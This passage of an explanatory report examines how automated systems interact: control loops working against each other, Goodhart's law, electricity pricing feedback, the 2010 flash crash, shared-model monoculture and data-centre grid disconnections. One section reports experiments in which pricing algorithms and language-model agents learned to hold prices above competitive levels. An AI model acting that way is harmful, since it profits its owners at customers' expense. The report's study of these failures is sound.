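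Slowing the systems down slows the growth of the errors but does not stop it. If each system corrects a tenth of its error instead of half, the errors grow by 2% a round instead of 10%. Whatever speeds the two systems run at, some pattern of errors will keep growing.

A joint test could easily miss the problem. If the price and employment are both 1 too high, both systems cut back and the errors fall to a tenth of their size in one round. Mundell noticed the same thing about his two policies, which move in the same direction under either pairing when a country has inflation and an outflow of money. If only the price is wrong at the start, its error halves in the first round, as System A's designers promised. The error doesn't exceed its starting size until the eighth round, by which time employment is also more than 1 too low. A test should therefore include errors in opposite directions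 and run for many rounds.

### The relative gain test

Engineers who run chemical plants have a quicker check, which Edgar Bristol proposed in 1966. The relative gain compares an instrument's effect on its own goal in two situations: when the other instruments stay fixed, and when the other systems hold their own goals perfectly. ("Gain" here simply means the size of an effect.)

With the subsidy fixed, an extra unit of allowance raises the price by 1. If System B is holding employment steady, it responds to the 1.2 extra units of employment by cutting the subsidy by 1.2, which lowers the price by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The net effect on the price is 1 − 1.44 = −0.44. The relative gain is the ratio of the two effects:

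1 / (1 − 1.44) ≈ −2.3

The minus sign means that System B's response reverses the effect of System A's instrument, so when System A cuts the allowance to lower the price, the price ends up higher. The sign changes once System B offsets about 70% of the allowance's effect on employment. *Interaction*, a textbook chapter on control loops, gives a similar example in which one controller's effect on its target shrinks as the other controller is tightened, and eventually turns negative.

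Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005), in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, advise engineers to pair each goal with an input so that the relative gain is close to 1, and to avoid pairings with a negative relative gain. In one of their examples, a soft drink is 20% sugar and the two goals are its amount and sweetness. The relative gain for controlling the amount is 0.2 with the sugar flow and 0.8 with the water flow, so the water should control the amount and the sugar the sweetness. The relative gain doesn't depend on units, which is useful when one goal is measured in jobs and the other in euros.

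They also explain that when controllers keep adjusting until their error is gone, a negative value means at least one of three things: the whole arrangement is unstable, the system with the negative value is unstable by itself, or the others become unstable when someone switches it off. This problem can stay hidden while all the systems are running. Suppose that engineers reverse System A, so that it raises the allowance by 0.1 for each unit by which the price is too high. With System B also running, the errors eventually shrink by about 7% a round. But if someone switches System B off, or the subsidy reaches its limit, the price error grows by 10% a round.

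In the swapped pairing the relative gain is about 3.3, which is positive but well above 1. That fits the slow progress in the table, where the errors take seven rounds to halve. Skogestad and Postlethwaite regard values of about 5 to 10 or more as a sign that a process is fundamentally hard to control. A positive value is weaker evidence when there are more systems. With two, it means engineers can tune the controllers so that either can slow down or stop without making the other unstable. Four systems can be unstable even when they have a perfect set of relative gains.

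An organisation can measure the relative gain by moving the allowance by hand twice, once with System B paused and once with it running, and comparing the effects on the price. The result depends on accurate measurements. If both side effects were 0.9 instead of 1.2, the relative gain of the original pairing would be +5.3, and the organisation should keep that pairing.

### A third goal

Now the government adds a wage goal but no new instrument. Wages start on target, and each unit of allowance raises them by 0.4 and each unit of subsidy by 0.6. The settings that meet the price and employment goals (+5 allowance and −5 subsidy) change wages by 2 − 3 = −1, so wages end up 1 below target. The government can meet any two of its goals, but the settings that do so determine how far it misses the third.

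| Goals met | Change in allowance | Change in subsidy | Result for the remaining goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price and employment | +5 | −5 | Wages 1 too low |
| Price and wages | −5 | +3.3 | Employment 3.7 too low |
| Employment and wages | +1.9 | −1.3 | Price 1.4 too high |

Better software cannot remove this conflict. A more capable System A would only reach one of these rows sooner. Central banks face a version of this problem when they must weigh inflation against employment with little more than an interest rate. So do regulators who ration power between data centres and other users.

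### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs | Who must choose the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reassign the instruments | Instability, if there are enough instruments | Little money, but each owner gives up an instrument, and correction may be slow | Nobody, because all the goals remain within reach. Someone with authority over both systems must order the swap |
| Add an instrument | A shortage of instruments | Money, new side effects and a new test of every pairing | Nobody, if it works. Whoever controls the budget decides whether the extra goal is worth the expense |
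| Rank the goals | Contradictory commands | Large misses on the lower goals | Whoever answers for the goals, because a ranking is an extreme set of weights |
| Use one weighted objective | Instability; it also turns a shortage of instruments into a compromise | An accurate model of all the effects, which someone must keep up to date | The government or board that answers for the results, with advice from developers |

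A government should first check how it has paired instruments with goals, because swapping them is easy and doesn't require giving up a goal. But a swap can't supply a missing instrument. For the wage goal, the government might introduce a tax credit for low earners. If the credit raised wages by 1 per unit and affected nothing else, one unit would complete the solution. A real credit would also encourage people to look for work, so the government would have to add another row and column of estimates to the matrix.

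Ranking is popular in engineering because it is simple. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in mobile networks. Operators can now install control applications from different suppliers, and each application adjusts radio network settings to improve something different, such as energy use or download speed. Some conflicts are obvious, as when two applications set the same parameter to different values. In an implicit conflict, applications pursue different goals through different settings and still harm one another. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) notes that such conflicts often stay hidden because the dependence is not immediately evident. Systems A and B have a conflict of this kind. Wadud and colleagues reviewed 106 papers, few of which help with implicit conflicts. They found no adequate end-to-end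 evaluation of these conflicts and little checking of whether a remedy had worked.

*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025) describes a remedy that gives one application priority and rejects conflicting decisions from the rest. This would stop the runaway errors in the electricity example. But if System A has priority and the government freezes the subsidy, System A cuts the allowance by 1 in total, which brings the price to its target and leaves employment 2.2 too low. That is more than twice as far off as at the start, even though some settings would meet both goals. Giving one system priority makes more sense when no settings meet both goals, or when one goal is a strict limit, such as preventing blackouts.

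With a weighted objective, a single system sets both instruments to minimise the weighted sum of the squared errors. For the price and employment alone, any positive weights give the same solution, which meets both goals exactly. With the wage goal added, the weights determine how far each goal is missed, and there is no technical basis for calling one outcome correct. Equal weights leave the price 0.45 too high, employment 0.17 too low and wages 0.62 too low. If the weight on wages is four times as large, the wage error falls to 0.29, but the price error rises to 0.85 and the employment error to 0.32.

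Developers often choose the weights anyway, by choosing what a model predicts. In *Bridging the Gap*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2023) describe how the US tax authority audits people on low incomes disproportionately, although people on high incomes misreport more. Audits of poorer people are cheaper. When researchers had the model predict the amount misreported instead of the probability of misreporting, audits became considerably more equitable, even without an explicit fairness rule. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues argue that these are policy choices and that developers should not make them alone. They also acknowledge that some goals are hard to put on one scale. The worst case is a goal that nobody lists. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) points out, in discussing automated tax policy, that a system that learns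 by trial and error gives no weight to anything outside its goal function and explicit constraints.

Joint control also depends more on accurate estimates of the instruments' effects. Skogestad and Postlethwaite write that a central controller can always outperform separate ones, but that the improvement must justify the cost of a detailed model. In the example, the two instruments' effects nearly cancel, so each unit of the combined move reduces each error by only 0.2, and the joint solution has to change both instruments by 5 units to correct errors of 1. If the side effects were really 0.9, the same move would make both errors 50% larger.

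Montiel Olea and colleagues show the danger of treating such estimates as exact. In their simplest case, with one goal and one instrument, a policymaker who does so will do worse than doing nothing 31% of the time if the true effect is no larger than the standard error of its estimate. The average loss is infinite, because an estimate close to zero leads to an enormous action. They recommend a dampened rule, which divides the estimate by the sum of its square and the variance of its noise. For an estimated effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2, the undampened rule gives 1/0.2 = 5 units, and the dampened rule gives 0.2/(0.04 + 0.04) = 2.5. With two or more goals, the dampened rule can do slightly worse than doing nothing when the instrument is badly suited to the goals, but for a single instrument its average loss is at most 10.4% higher.

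### When a measure hides the conflict

The calculations so far assume that each system measures its goal directly, but most systems use a stand-in, such as the number of names on payrolls for employment. This exposes them to Goodhart's law, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) states as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

One reason is that a stand-in equals the goal plus some error, and a system that searches for very high scores will increasingly find cases where the error is large. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*, the harm depends on how common extreme errors are relative to extreme values of the goal. As they become more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. Sienicki and Sienicki add that not every stand-in turns harmful, and that an organisation should test one under the pressures and interventions it will guide,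 because a good correlation in old data is not enough.

A stand-in can also keep a real conflict from showing up in the matrix. Suppose that factories with less power cut their workers' hours instead of dismissing them. The payroll count does not change, so the allowance seems to have no effect on employment, and the entry of 1.2 becomes 0. The relative gain is then 1 / (1 − 0) = 1, the best possible score. The two systems settle after System B raises the subsidy by 1 and System A cuts the allowance by 2.2, and both report that they have met their goals. But if employment means the amount of work people have, it has changed by 1 − (1.2 × 2.2) = −1.64, which leaves it 2.64 too low, compared with 1 at the start.

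Adding systems can make a good measure fail even if no single system would. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this accidental steering. In his simplest model, improving a measure helps the goal up to a threshold and harms it beyond that. If the threshold is 10 and three agencies each run a system that can raise the measure by 4, any one or two of the systems are safe. The third takes the total to 12, but a trial of that system alone would not reveal the problem.

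The best protection is a second measure that none of the systems uses. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe how US researchers checked a child-protection tool's risk scores against injury records from a children's hospital. For Systems A and B, a regular household survey of hours worked would provide such a measure, as long as nobody makes it System B's new target.

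## Tracing the couplings: feedback loops and shared designs

The matrix for Systems A and B contained effects that somebody had already thought to measure. Most organisations don't know which of their own systems affect one another, let alone which systems at other firms affect them, so they have to find the couplings before they can estimate their strength.

### Drawing the map

A coupling map needs four facts about each system: what it observes, what it changes, how fast it acts, and which other systems observe the change. The inventory already lists what each system observes and how fast it acts. Finding the other two facts means asking several people, because those who run a system usually know its inputs much better than they know who reacts to its outputs. Here is a map for an imaginary city.

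| System | What it observes | What it changes | How fast | Which systems observe the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility's price software | Total demand | Price of electricity | Every five minutes | Home devices, factory scheduler |
| Home heating and charging devices | Price of electricity | Demand | Within five minutes | Price software |
| Factory scheduler | Price of electricity, wages | Demand, number of shifts | Overnight | Price software, staffing software |
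| Staffing agency's software | Shifts that factories request | Wages it offers | Daily | Factory scheduler |

The mapmaker draws each coupling as an arrow from the system that makes a change to the one that observes it. A feedback loop appears as a path of arrows that returns to its starting point. One loop here runs from the price software to the home devices and back, and the utility's engineers would probably know about it. A slower loop links the factories and the staffing agency. It involves two firms, and neither has much reason to look for it.

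Arrows between firms mostly pass through something that many parties use, such as a price, a queue, a road or a shared fraud list, so it saves time to list these things first and then ask which systems react to each one and which can affect it. An essay on Schneier on Security, *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, describes what could happen when nobody does this. After a failure at one cloud company, its customers' AI agents rent servers from rival companies, whose own agents mistake the rush for a cyberattack and block the new customers. Firms switch to servers on their own premises, demand for electricity jumps, and the utilities' agents impose blackouts. Although the story is fictional, a cloud company or a utility could check each arrow in it.

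Two systems with no arrow between them can still fail together if they share a design, so each row of the map should also name the system's supplier, underlying model and main data source. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) proposes a graphical language, Agentology, for drawing interacting AI systems, but a spreadsheet and a whiteboard are enough for a first attempt.

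### Crossing a threshold one step at a time

Most feedback loops are harmless. The dangerous ones have a high gain, which is the size of a disturbance after one trip round the loop divided by its size before. A disturbance grows if the gain is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The gain of a simple loop is the product of the strengths of its links.

Suppose the price of electricity in a region rises by $1 per megawatt-hour for every extra 100 MW of demand. The utility announces a new price every five minutes, based on demand in the previous five. Customers can let a device decide when to heat water, cool rooms and charge the car. Each tenth of customers that hands over these decisions cuts demand by 12 MW for every $1 rise in the last announced price, and increases it by 12 MW for every $1 fall.

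With a tenth of customers automated, the gain is 12/100 = 0.12. If a brief surge pushes the price $10 above normal, the devices cut demand by 120 MW, and the next price is $1.20 below normal. The price after that is 14 cents above normal, and the disturbance is effectively over. Each additional tenth of customers automated adds 0.12 to the gain.

| Customers automated | Gain | Size of a $10 swing after 50 minutes | Time until the swing is below $1 |
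| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.12 | Less than 1 cent | 10 minutes |
| 50% | 0.60 | 6 cents | 25 minutes |
| 70% | 0.84 | $1.75 | 70 minutes |
| 80% | 0.96 | $6.65 | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 90% | 1.08 | $21.59 | Never |

The swings die out slowly at 80%, but at 90% each swing is 8% larger than the last, and they keep growing until the devices have nothing left to switch off or the price reaches a legal limit. Every device works as its maker promised, using less electricity when it is expensive and more when it is cheap. The step from 80% to 90% is the same size as the previous eight, all of which went well, so a manager who relied on experience would have approved it.

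Delay causes the trouble because the devices respond to the previous price. By the time they cut demand, the surge has passed, and the cut creates a new disturbance in the opposite direction. If the devices could respond during the surge, even a strong response would calm the market. At 90% automation, a surge that would otherwise raise the price by $10 would raise it by only 10/(1 + 1.08) = $4.81.

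Systems A and B kept diverging even when they acted more slowly, because they were moving their instruments in the wrong directions. Slowing down the home devices does help, because they move demand in the right direction but too late and too far. If every device moved only halfway to its new setting after each price, the $10 surge would lead to a price $5.40 below normal, and then one 22 cents above normal. However, customers have little reason to choose a slower device, because a faster one would save them more money and the instability it adds would affect everyone.

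### Slower recovery as a warning

The last column of the table shows that the time a disturbance takes to fade roughly quadruples between 70% and 80%, well before anything fails. Researchers who study sudden changes in ecosystems and climate call this warning sign critical slowing down. A utility could detect the trend by recording how long prices take to settle after each surge, and could estimate the gain by dividing the size of each swing by the size of the previous one.

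Real prices are noisy, which makes single swings hard to measure, but the size of the noise can help show how strong the feedback loop is. Suppose random changes in demand would move the price by $2 in a typical interval if no customer were automated. The loop amplifies these movements, so the typical deviation from the normal price is still about $2 at 10% automation but rises to $3.70 at 70% and $7.10 at 80%. Other changes, such as more wind power, could also cause an increase like this, so the utility would need to compare it with the recovery times.

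Slower recovery gives a warning only if the gain rises gradually and somebody is monitoring recovery times. If a manufacturer switched on a new feature in a fifth of all homes overnight, the region could go from 70% to 90% with no slow recovery in between.

### Real-time electricity prices

The invented region is a simple case of a more general model in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011). The paper studies what happens when retail customers pay the wholesale price of electricity, which most US regional markets updated every five minutes. In the basic version, the grid operator predicts that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one and sets the price at the cost of supplying one more unit. Customers then adjust their use by an amount the operator doesn't know in advance.

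Stability depends on how strongly consumers respond to the price compared with producers. In the invented region, for each extra dollar, producers supply 100 MW more and customers at 80% automation use 96 MW less, so the ratio, or gain, is 0.96. Roozbehani and colleagues proved that prices settle if the largest value of this ratio is below 1. They also found an upper limit on volatility proportional to 1/(1 − ratio). Raising the ratio from 0.84 to 0.96 quadruples this limit.

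A ratio above 1 doesn't always mean instability. In one of the paper's examples, the ratio reaches 2 by the usual measure of price sensitivity, yet the market is stable because part of the demand ignores the price. For the same reason, the paper concludes that exposing a small share of customers to real-time prices is fairly safe, and that the concern starts when a large share joins. The market was about 51 times as volatile as without real-time pricing in a simulated day when nearly all demand responded to the price, and 2.3 times as volatile in another when most demand did not. Those two simulations also differed in other assumptions, but in a further set, volatility also rose with the responsive share for given costs and preferences.

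Better forecasting helped only partly. When the operator used a weighted average of past demand instead of the latest figure, no choice of weights made the simulated market stable from every starting point once the ratio exceeded 1.05, although small disturbances were easier to contain.

The model leaves out congested power lines, limits on generators and uncertainty about supply. Roozbehani and colleagues point out that responsive demand may be desirable when supply is volatile. So the result supports checking the gain before enrolling more customers, but it is a weak argument against real-time pricing.

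### The crash of 6 May 2010

Share trading has already produced a failure of this kind, which investigators could reconstruct second by second. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the findings at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

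Investors were already nervous that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis (futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the company could have arranged one large trade, asked a broker to manage the sale or managed it by hand. It instead delegated the sale to a program that aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

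High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold large positions, bought many of the first contracts. So did arbitrageurs, who profit from differences between related prices. They bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the futures price fell by about 3%. The high-frequency traders then began passing contracts rapidly back and forth. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of that morning's number.

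At that moment the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling, partly because investors had left standing orders to sell if a price dropped below a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

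A coupling map of the afternoon might look like this.

| System | What it observed | What it changed | How fast | Which systems observed the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fund's selling program | Volume in the previous minute | Number of futures for sale | Minute by minute | High-frequency and arbitrage programs |
| High-frequency programs | Futures prices and orders | Futures prices and volume | Milliseconds | Selling program, arbitrage programs |
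| Arbitrage programs | Gap between futures and share prices | Both prices | Seconds or less | Programs in both markets |
| Standing orders to sell | Price of one share | Number of shares for sale | As soon as the price hit the set level | Other standing orders for that share |

The first two rows form a feedback loop through trading volume. The selling program's designers used volume to estimate how much selling the market could absorb, but contracts that traders pass among themselves add to volume without adding buyers. Because the program sold at a rate of 9% of volume, the loop can sustain itself once each contract sold leads to more than about 11 contracts of trading (1/0.09). If high-frequency traders accounted for 49% of volume during those 14 seconds, the whole market traded about 55,000 contracts, which would have allowed the program to sell almost 5,000 more. Kirilenko and colleagues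 found that high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on that day or the three days before.

Kirilenko and colleagues' most striking result is that high-frequency traders didn't behave unusually during the crash. They measured how the holdings of 16 such accounts moved with the price, second by second, and found the same pattern as on the previous three days. But the traders' strategy depended on selling within seconds, and the buyer was often another high-frequency trader. Waddell & Reed's large sale was not obviously reckless either. According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, firms like it may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble.

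### The dispute over causes

The regulators' report attributed the crash to a large, badly timed sale in a fragile market. In April 2015, police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader based in Britain, whom prosecutors accused of spoofing, or placing large sell orders that he never meant to carry out. The CFTC alleged that his spoofing had "directly contributed" to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, but his plea does not establish how much the orders contributed to the crash. He did not intend the orders to be filled, so they could move the price only by changing what other traders and their programs did.

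A third explanation is that a coupling stopped working. In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen present what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down, leaving the fund to sell into a single market with few buyers. An article on this research in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, adds that share prices on different exchanges stopped matching just before the crash, and that the first shares to show these gaps were the first to crash. A map should therefore mark the couplings that normally steady the system, because losing one can be as dangerous as gaining a harmful one.

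Analysts have disagreed about even the basic facts. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never submitted orders designed to trade immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its orders were designed to do so. The evidence for feedback between programs is stronger than the evidence for any single trigger. The sale was nearly 20 times as large as the high-frequency traders' greatest holdings, so it probably mattered, but the same order would probably not have had the same effect on a calm day with many buyers.

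### Shared designs

Systems with a shared design can fail together without the chain of effects that a feedback loop needs, because they make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose that ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly reject the same person is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. If the ten programs are identical, it is 5%. Each employer's error rate is 5% in both cases, so auditing one employer's error rate cannot reveal which case applies.

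Programs that overlap only partly can still wrongly reject the same people. If the ten programs differ but share a flaw that affects 1% of good applicants, at least 1% of good applicants will be wrongly rejected by all ten. That is far closer to the result for identical software than for independent software.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared system can make even average outcomes worse. This challenges the usual argument for accepting the risk of sharing one, which is that it does better on average and causes harm only when something unexpected happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, ranking the candidates with either their own recruiters or an algorithm available to both. The recruiters at the two firms judge independently, while the algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same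 ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Under two fairly natural conditions on the rankings, there is always some level of accuracy at which the algorithm is each firm's best choice whatever the other does, yet the firms would together hire better people if both used their recruiters.

An invented case shows how this can happen. One candidate is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. A firm's recruiters rank the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. Otherwise, they rank the candidate too low for either firm to reach. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring this candidate.

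| The firm uses | If the other firm uses its recruiters | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| The algorithm | 56% | 40% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it, and each has a 40% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate instead of the 42% it would have if both used recruiters. Two independent sets of recruiters both miss the candidate 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. With the shared algorithm, the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake, so both miss 20% of the time. If one firm used the algorithm and the other used recruiters, they would find the candidate 92% of the time, the best result of any arrangement, but neither firm wants to be the one that keeps its recruiters.

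In this example, the harm arises only when the algorithm's accuracy is between 75% and 84%. Below 75%, a firm does better with its recruiters when the other firm has adopted the algorithm. Above 84%, both firms are better off sharing the algorithm than using two sets of recruiters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture (2026)* derives a limit on how much total welfare a related hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to that market. This is reassuring about total welfare, at least in that model, but total welfare can be high even when every employer rejects the same few people.

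### Do different language models make different mistakes?

An organisation might hope to avoid monoculture by buying from several suppliers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether that works. They used 71 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the answers matched on questions both got wrong, so that models would not count as similar just because both were right.

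In the set of 71 models, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger set, which had more options per question, they matched 42% of the time instead of 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they were unrelated. Based on a regression for the smaller set, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong.

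Some of this agreement may have little to do with shared designs, because a question with one tempting wrong answer would mislead independent thinkers in the same way. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, and the models they studied date from 2024 or earlier. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* also reports frequent agreement. When models failed a question about Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote could not identify which one.

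This matters for the bank that installs a second program to check the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others' answers, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. A bank should therefore test the checking program on files the first program is known to have got wrong, and count how many of those errors it catches.

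Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 language models, real CVs and real job descriptions. In one version, every firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of them were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the figure overstates the injustice, but using different models did not make the firms' decisions independent.

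In a second version, each firm could hire only one person. When all firms used the same model, the best applicants were less likely to find a job than in the other markets with language models. Firms did best with the latest model from each company, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection. Greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity, as it does above 84% in the invented hiring example. Applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all firms shared one model, because the same people received several offers and could choose. Diversity therefore has drawbacks, and an organisation should ask who would bear the shared errors before adopting it.

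### Agents that learn to keep prices high

Programs can also learn from experience to act together. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews experiments in which independent pricing algorithms, competing repeatedly in a simulated market, learned to set prices above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues found this in 2020 with programs that learn by trial and error, and Fish and colleagues found it in 2024 with language models. Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations that began using pricing software in 2017. Researchers have similar worries about software that sets pay.

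One explanation is that the programs stop experimenting too early. Suppose that a program cuts its price, its rival does the same, and both earn less. The first program then rarely tries low prices again. If the rival has also learned to avoid them, prices remain high without any agreement or message between the two. Abada and Lambin found that forcing such programs to keep experimenting moves prices back towards the competitive level. Dou, Goldstein and Ji describe a similar trap in simulated financial trading, where programs learn to avoid aggressive trades after bad luck with them, and all end up trading cautiously. Each program earns its owner a good profit at the customers' expense.

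There is less evidence on herding, in which agents copy one another or react alike. Darius and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which trading agents in an automated electricity grid herd and make prices volatile. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI shopping agents' mistakes would leave market prices undistorted only if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and cancel out on average. The findings on correlated errors make the second condition doubtful. Manheim adds that systems often treat other agents' behaviour as noise, which is reasonable when those agents are many different people but much less so when they are copies of one program.

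### What simulations can establish

A simulation can prove that a system can fail even when none of its parts is faulty. It can also show which assumption a result depends on, as the pricing experiments did when forced experimentation lowered prices.

A simulation cannot show how likely the failure is in a real market, where people may notice the trouble and intervene. The simulated agents may also differ from those that firms use. Hadfield and Koh warn that even slight differences between human and AI behaviour can grow when many agents interact, and differences between AI models can presumably grow in the same way. The best model of 2024 scored only 33% better than guessing on tests of strategic economic reasoning, so experiments with models of that generation are a weak guide to how today's agents would compete.

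Measuring the links would narrow this gap, starting with the number that affects the result most. In the invented electricity region, that could be the 12 MW response of each tenth of customers to a $1 price rise. If the true figure is 10 MW, the gain at 90% automation is only 0.90, and the region could safely automate that share of its customers. If it is 14 MW, the gain is 0.98 at 70% and 1.12 at 80%. While the automated share is still small enough for the experiment to be harmless, the utility could measure the response by changing the price for a randomly chosen group of customers and comparing their electricity use with everyone else's.

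## Estimating the effects on electricity supply and prices

Grid operators have already measured some couplings between automated systems, because they record voltage and demand continuously and investigate large disturbances. Two of these disturbances involved sites disconnecting from the grid together, data centres in Virginia in one case and power stations in Spain and Portugal in the other. Simple protective devices, not AI, made the decisions in both cases, mostly by comparing the voltage with a fixed limit. The events are relevant because many owners had each delegated the decision to disconnect, usually with only their own site in mind. AI itself affects electricity mainly through the amount of power it uses, and there is a separate dispute about who pays for that.

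### Virginia, 22 July 2026

The larger of the Virginia events began at 7:56 a.m. with a mechanical failure on a 230-kilovolt (kV) transmission line in the north of the state. The utility's protective equipment correctly cleared the fault by taking the line out of service. According to a preliminary account from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., data centres in the area still switched to backup power. This removed 2,970 megawatts (MW) of demand.

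Voltage tends to rise on power lines that suddenly carry less power. The rise caused more data centres to switch, which removed another 1,099 MW. The two losses total 4,069 MW, but total demand on PJM's grid fell by only 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205, perhaps because other customers' use rose in the meantime. PJM estimates the loss at about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4% of demand.

Power stations were now producing more than customers were using, so the grid's frequency rose above its normal 60 hertz. Operators told power stations to produce less and used other equipment to lower the voltage. They restored the balance within nine minutes, well under the 30 that reliability standards allow. PJM reported large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant impact on reliability. However, Mark Henry, chief engineer at the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, wrote in *Large Load Risk*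 (2026) that the frequency spike was visible across the whole eastern grid and that conditions took longer than usual to return to normal.

The second wave was 37% as large as the first (1,099/2,970), a gain well below 1, and the disturbance died out. The ratio could be higher next time, because it depends on how many of the remaining sites have settings close to the voltage that the first wave produces.

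### Two safety routines meet, 10 July 2024

The July 2026 event was the largest of its kind that PJM had experienced. Two earlier events, in July 2024 and February 2025, had each removed about 1,500 MW. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the grid, investigated the July 2024 event and explained it in detail in its *Incident Review*.

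At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester failed on another 230 kV line. Many faults are temporary, such as a branch brushing against a wire, so utilities let equipment reconnect a line automatically in case the fault has cleared. This fault was permanent, so every attempt to reconnect the line caused another dip in voltage. The equipment tried three times at each end of the line, and the first attempts at the two ends coincided, so there were six dips in 82 seconds, including the one from the original fault. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, and the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

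Some of the data centres had a control scheme that counts dips. Typically, if it detects three within a minute, it switches the site to backup power until somebody reconnects it to the grid by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW left the grid and did not return for hours.

Given the recorded times, if every reconnection attempt after the first had come 45 seconds later, no minute would have contained three dips, and the typical scheme would have left its site on the grid. A limit of five dips a minute instead of three would also have kept the site connected. Both changes look trivial, but the utility would have needed to know how the data centres count dips, or the data centres would have needed to know how the utility reconnects its lines.

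The grid coped with this event too. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the voltage down from 7% above normal by switching off voltage-support equipment. NERC was concerned about future events because planners have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, not of so much demand.

### Why each setting made sense

For a data centre operator, switching to backup power at the first sign of trouble is sensible. Even a brief loss of power could interrupt customers' work, and a battery takes over almost instantly to keep the servers running. The cooling equipment is also sensitive to voltage. The batteries last only long enough to bridge a short disturbance or start a generator. Several voltage dips in quick succession may mean that a longer outage is coming, which is presumably why engineers programmed some sites to count them.

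Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that "no individual setting was wrong". Engineers chose cautious limits when the industry was too small to affect the grid noticeably. Companies then copied the same designs from campus to campus, so the sites came to react together. One 100 MW site disconnecting from the grid is a minor event, but forty with the same settings would remove 4,000 MW of demand together. Each site logged a successful transfer, so the sites' own records would not show the problem. The harm was an externality, borne by the grid's operators and the power stations that had to cut their output.

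Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, was harsher after the 2026 event, calling the data centres "too sensitive" about the voltage they will accept and saying that they disconnect too early. Savalia rejects that description of the 2024 event and blames two protection schemes that nobody had coordinated. If the data centres are too sensitive, they should change their settings, but if the problem is poor coordination, utilities should also publish how their lines reconnect and may have to change the timing.

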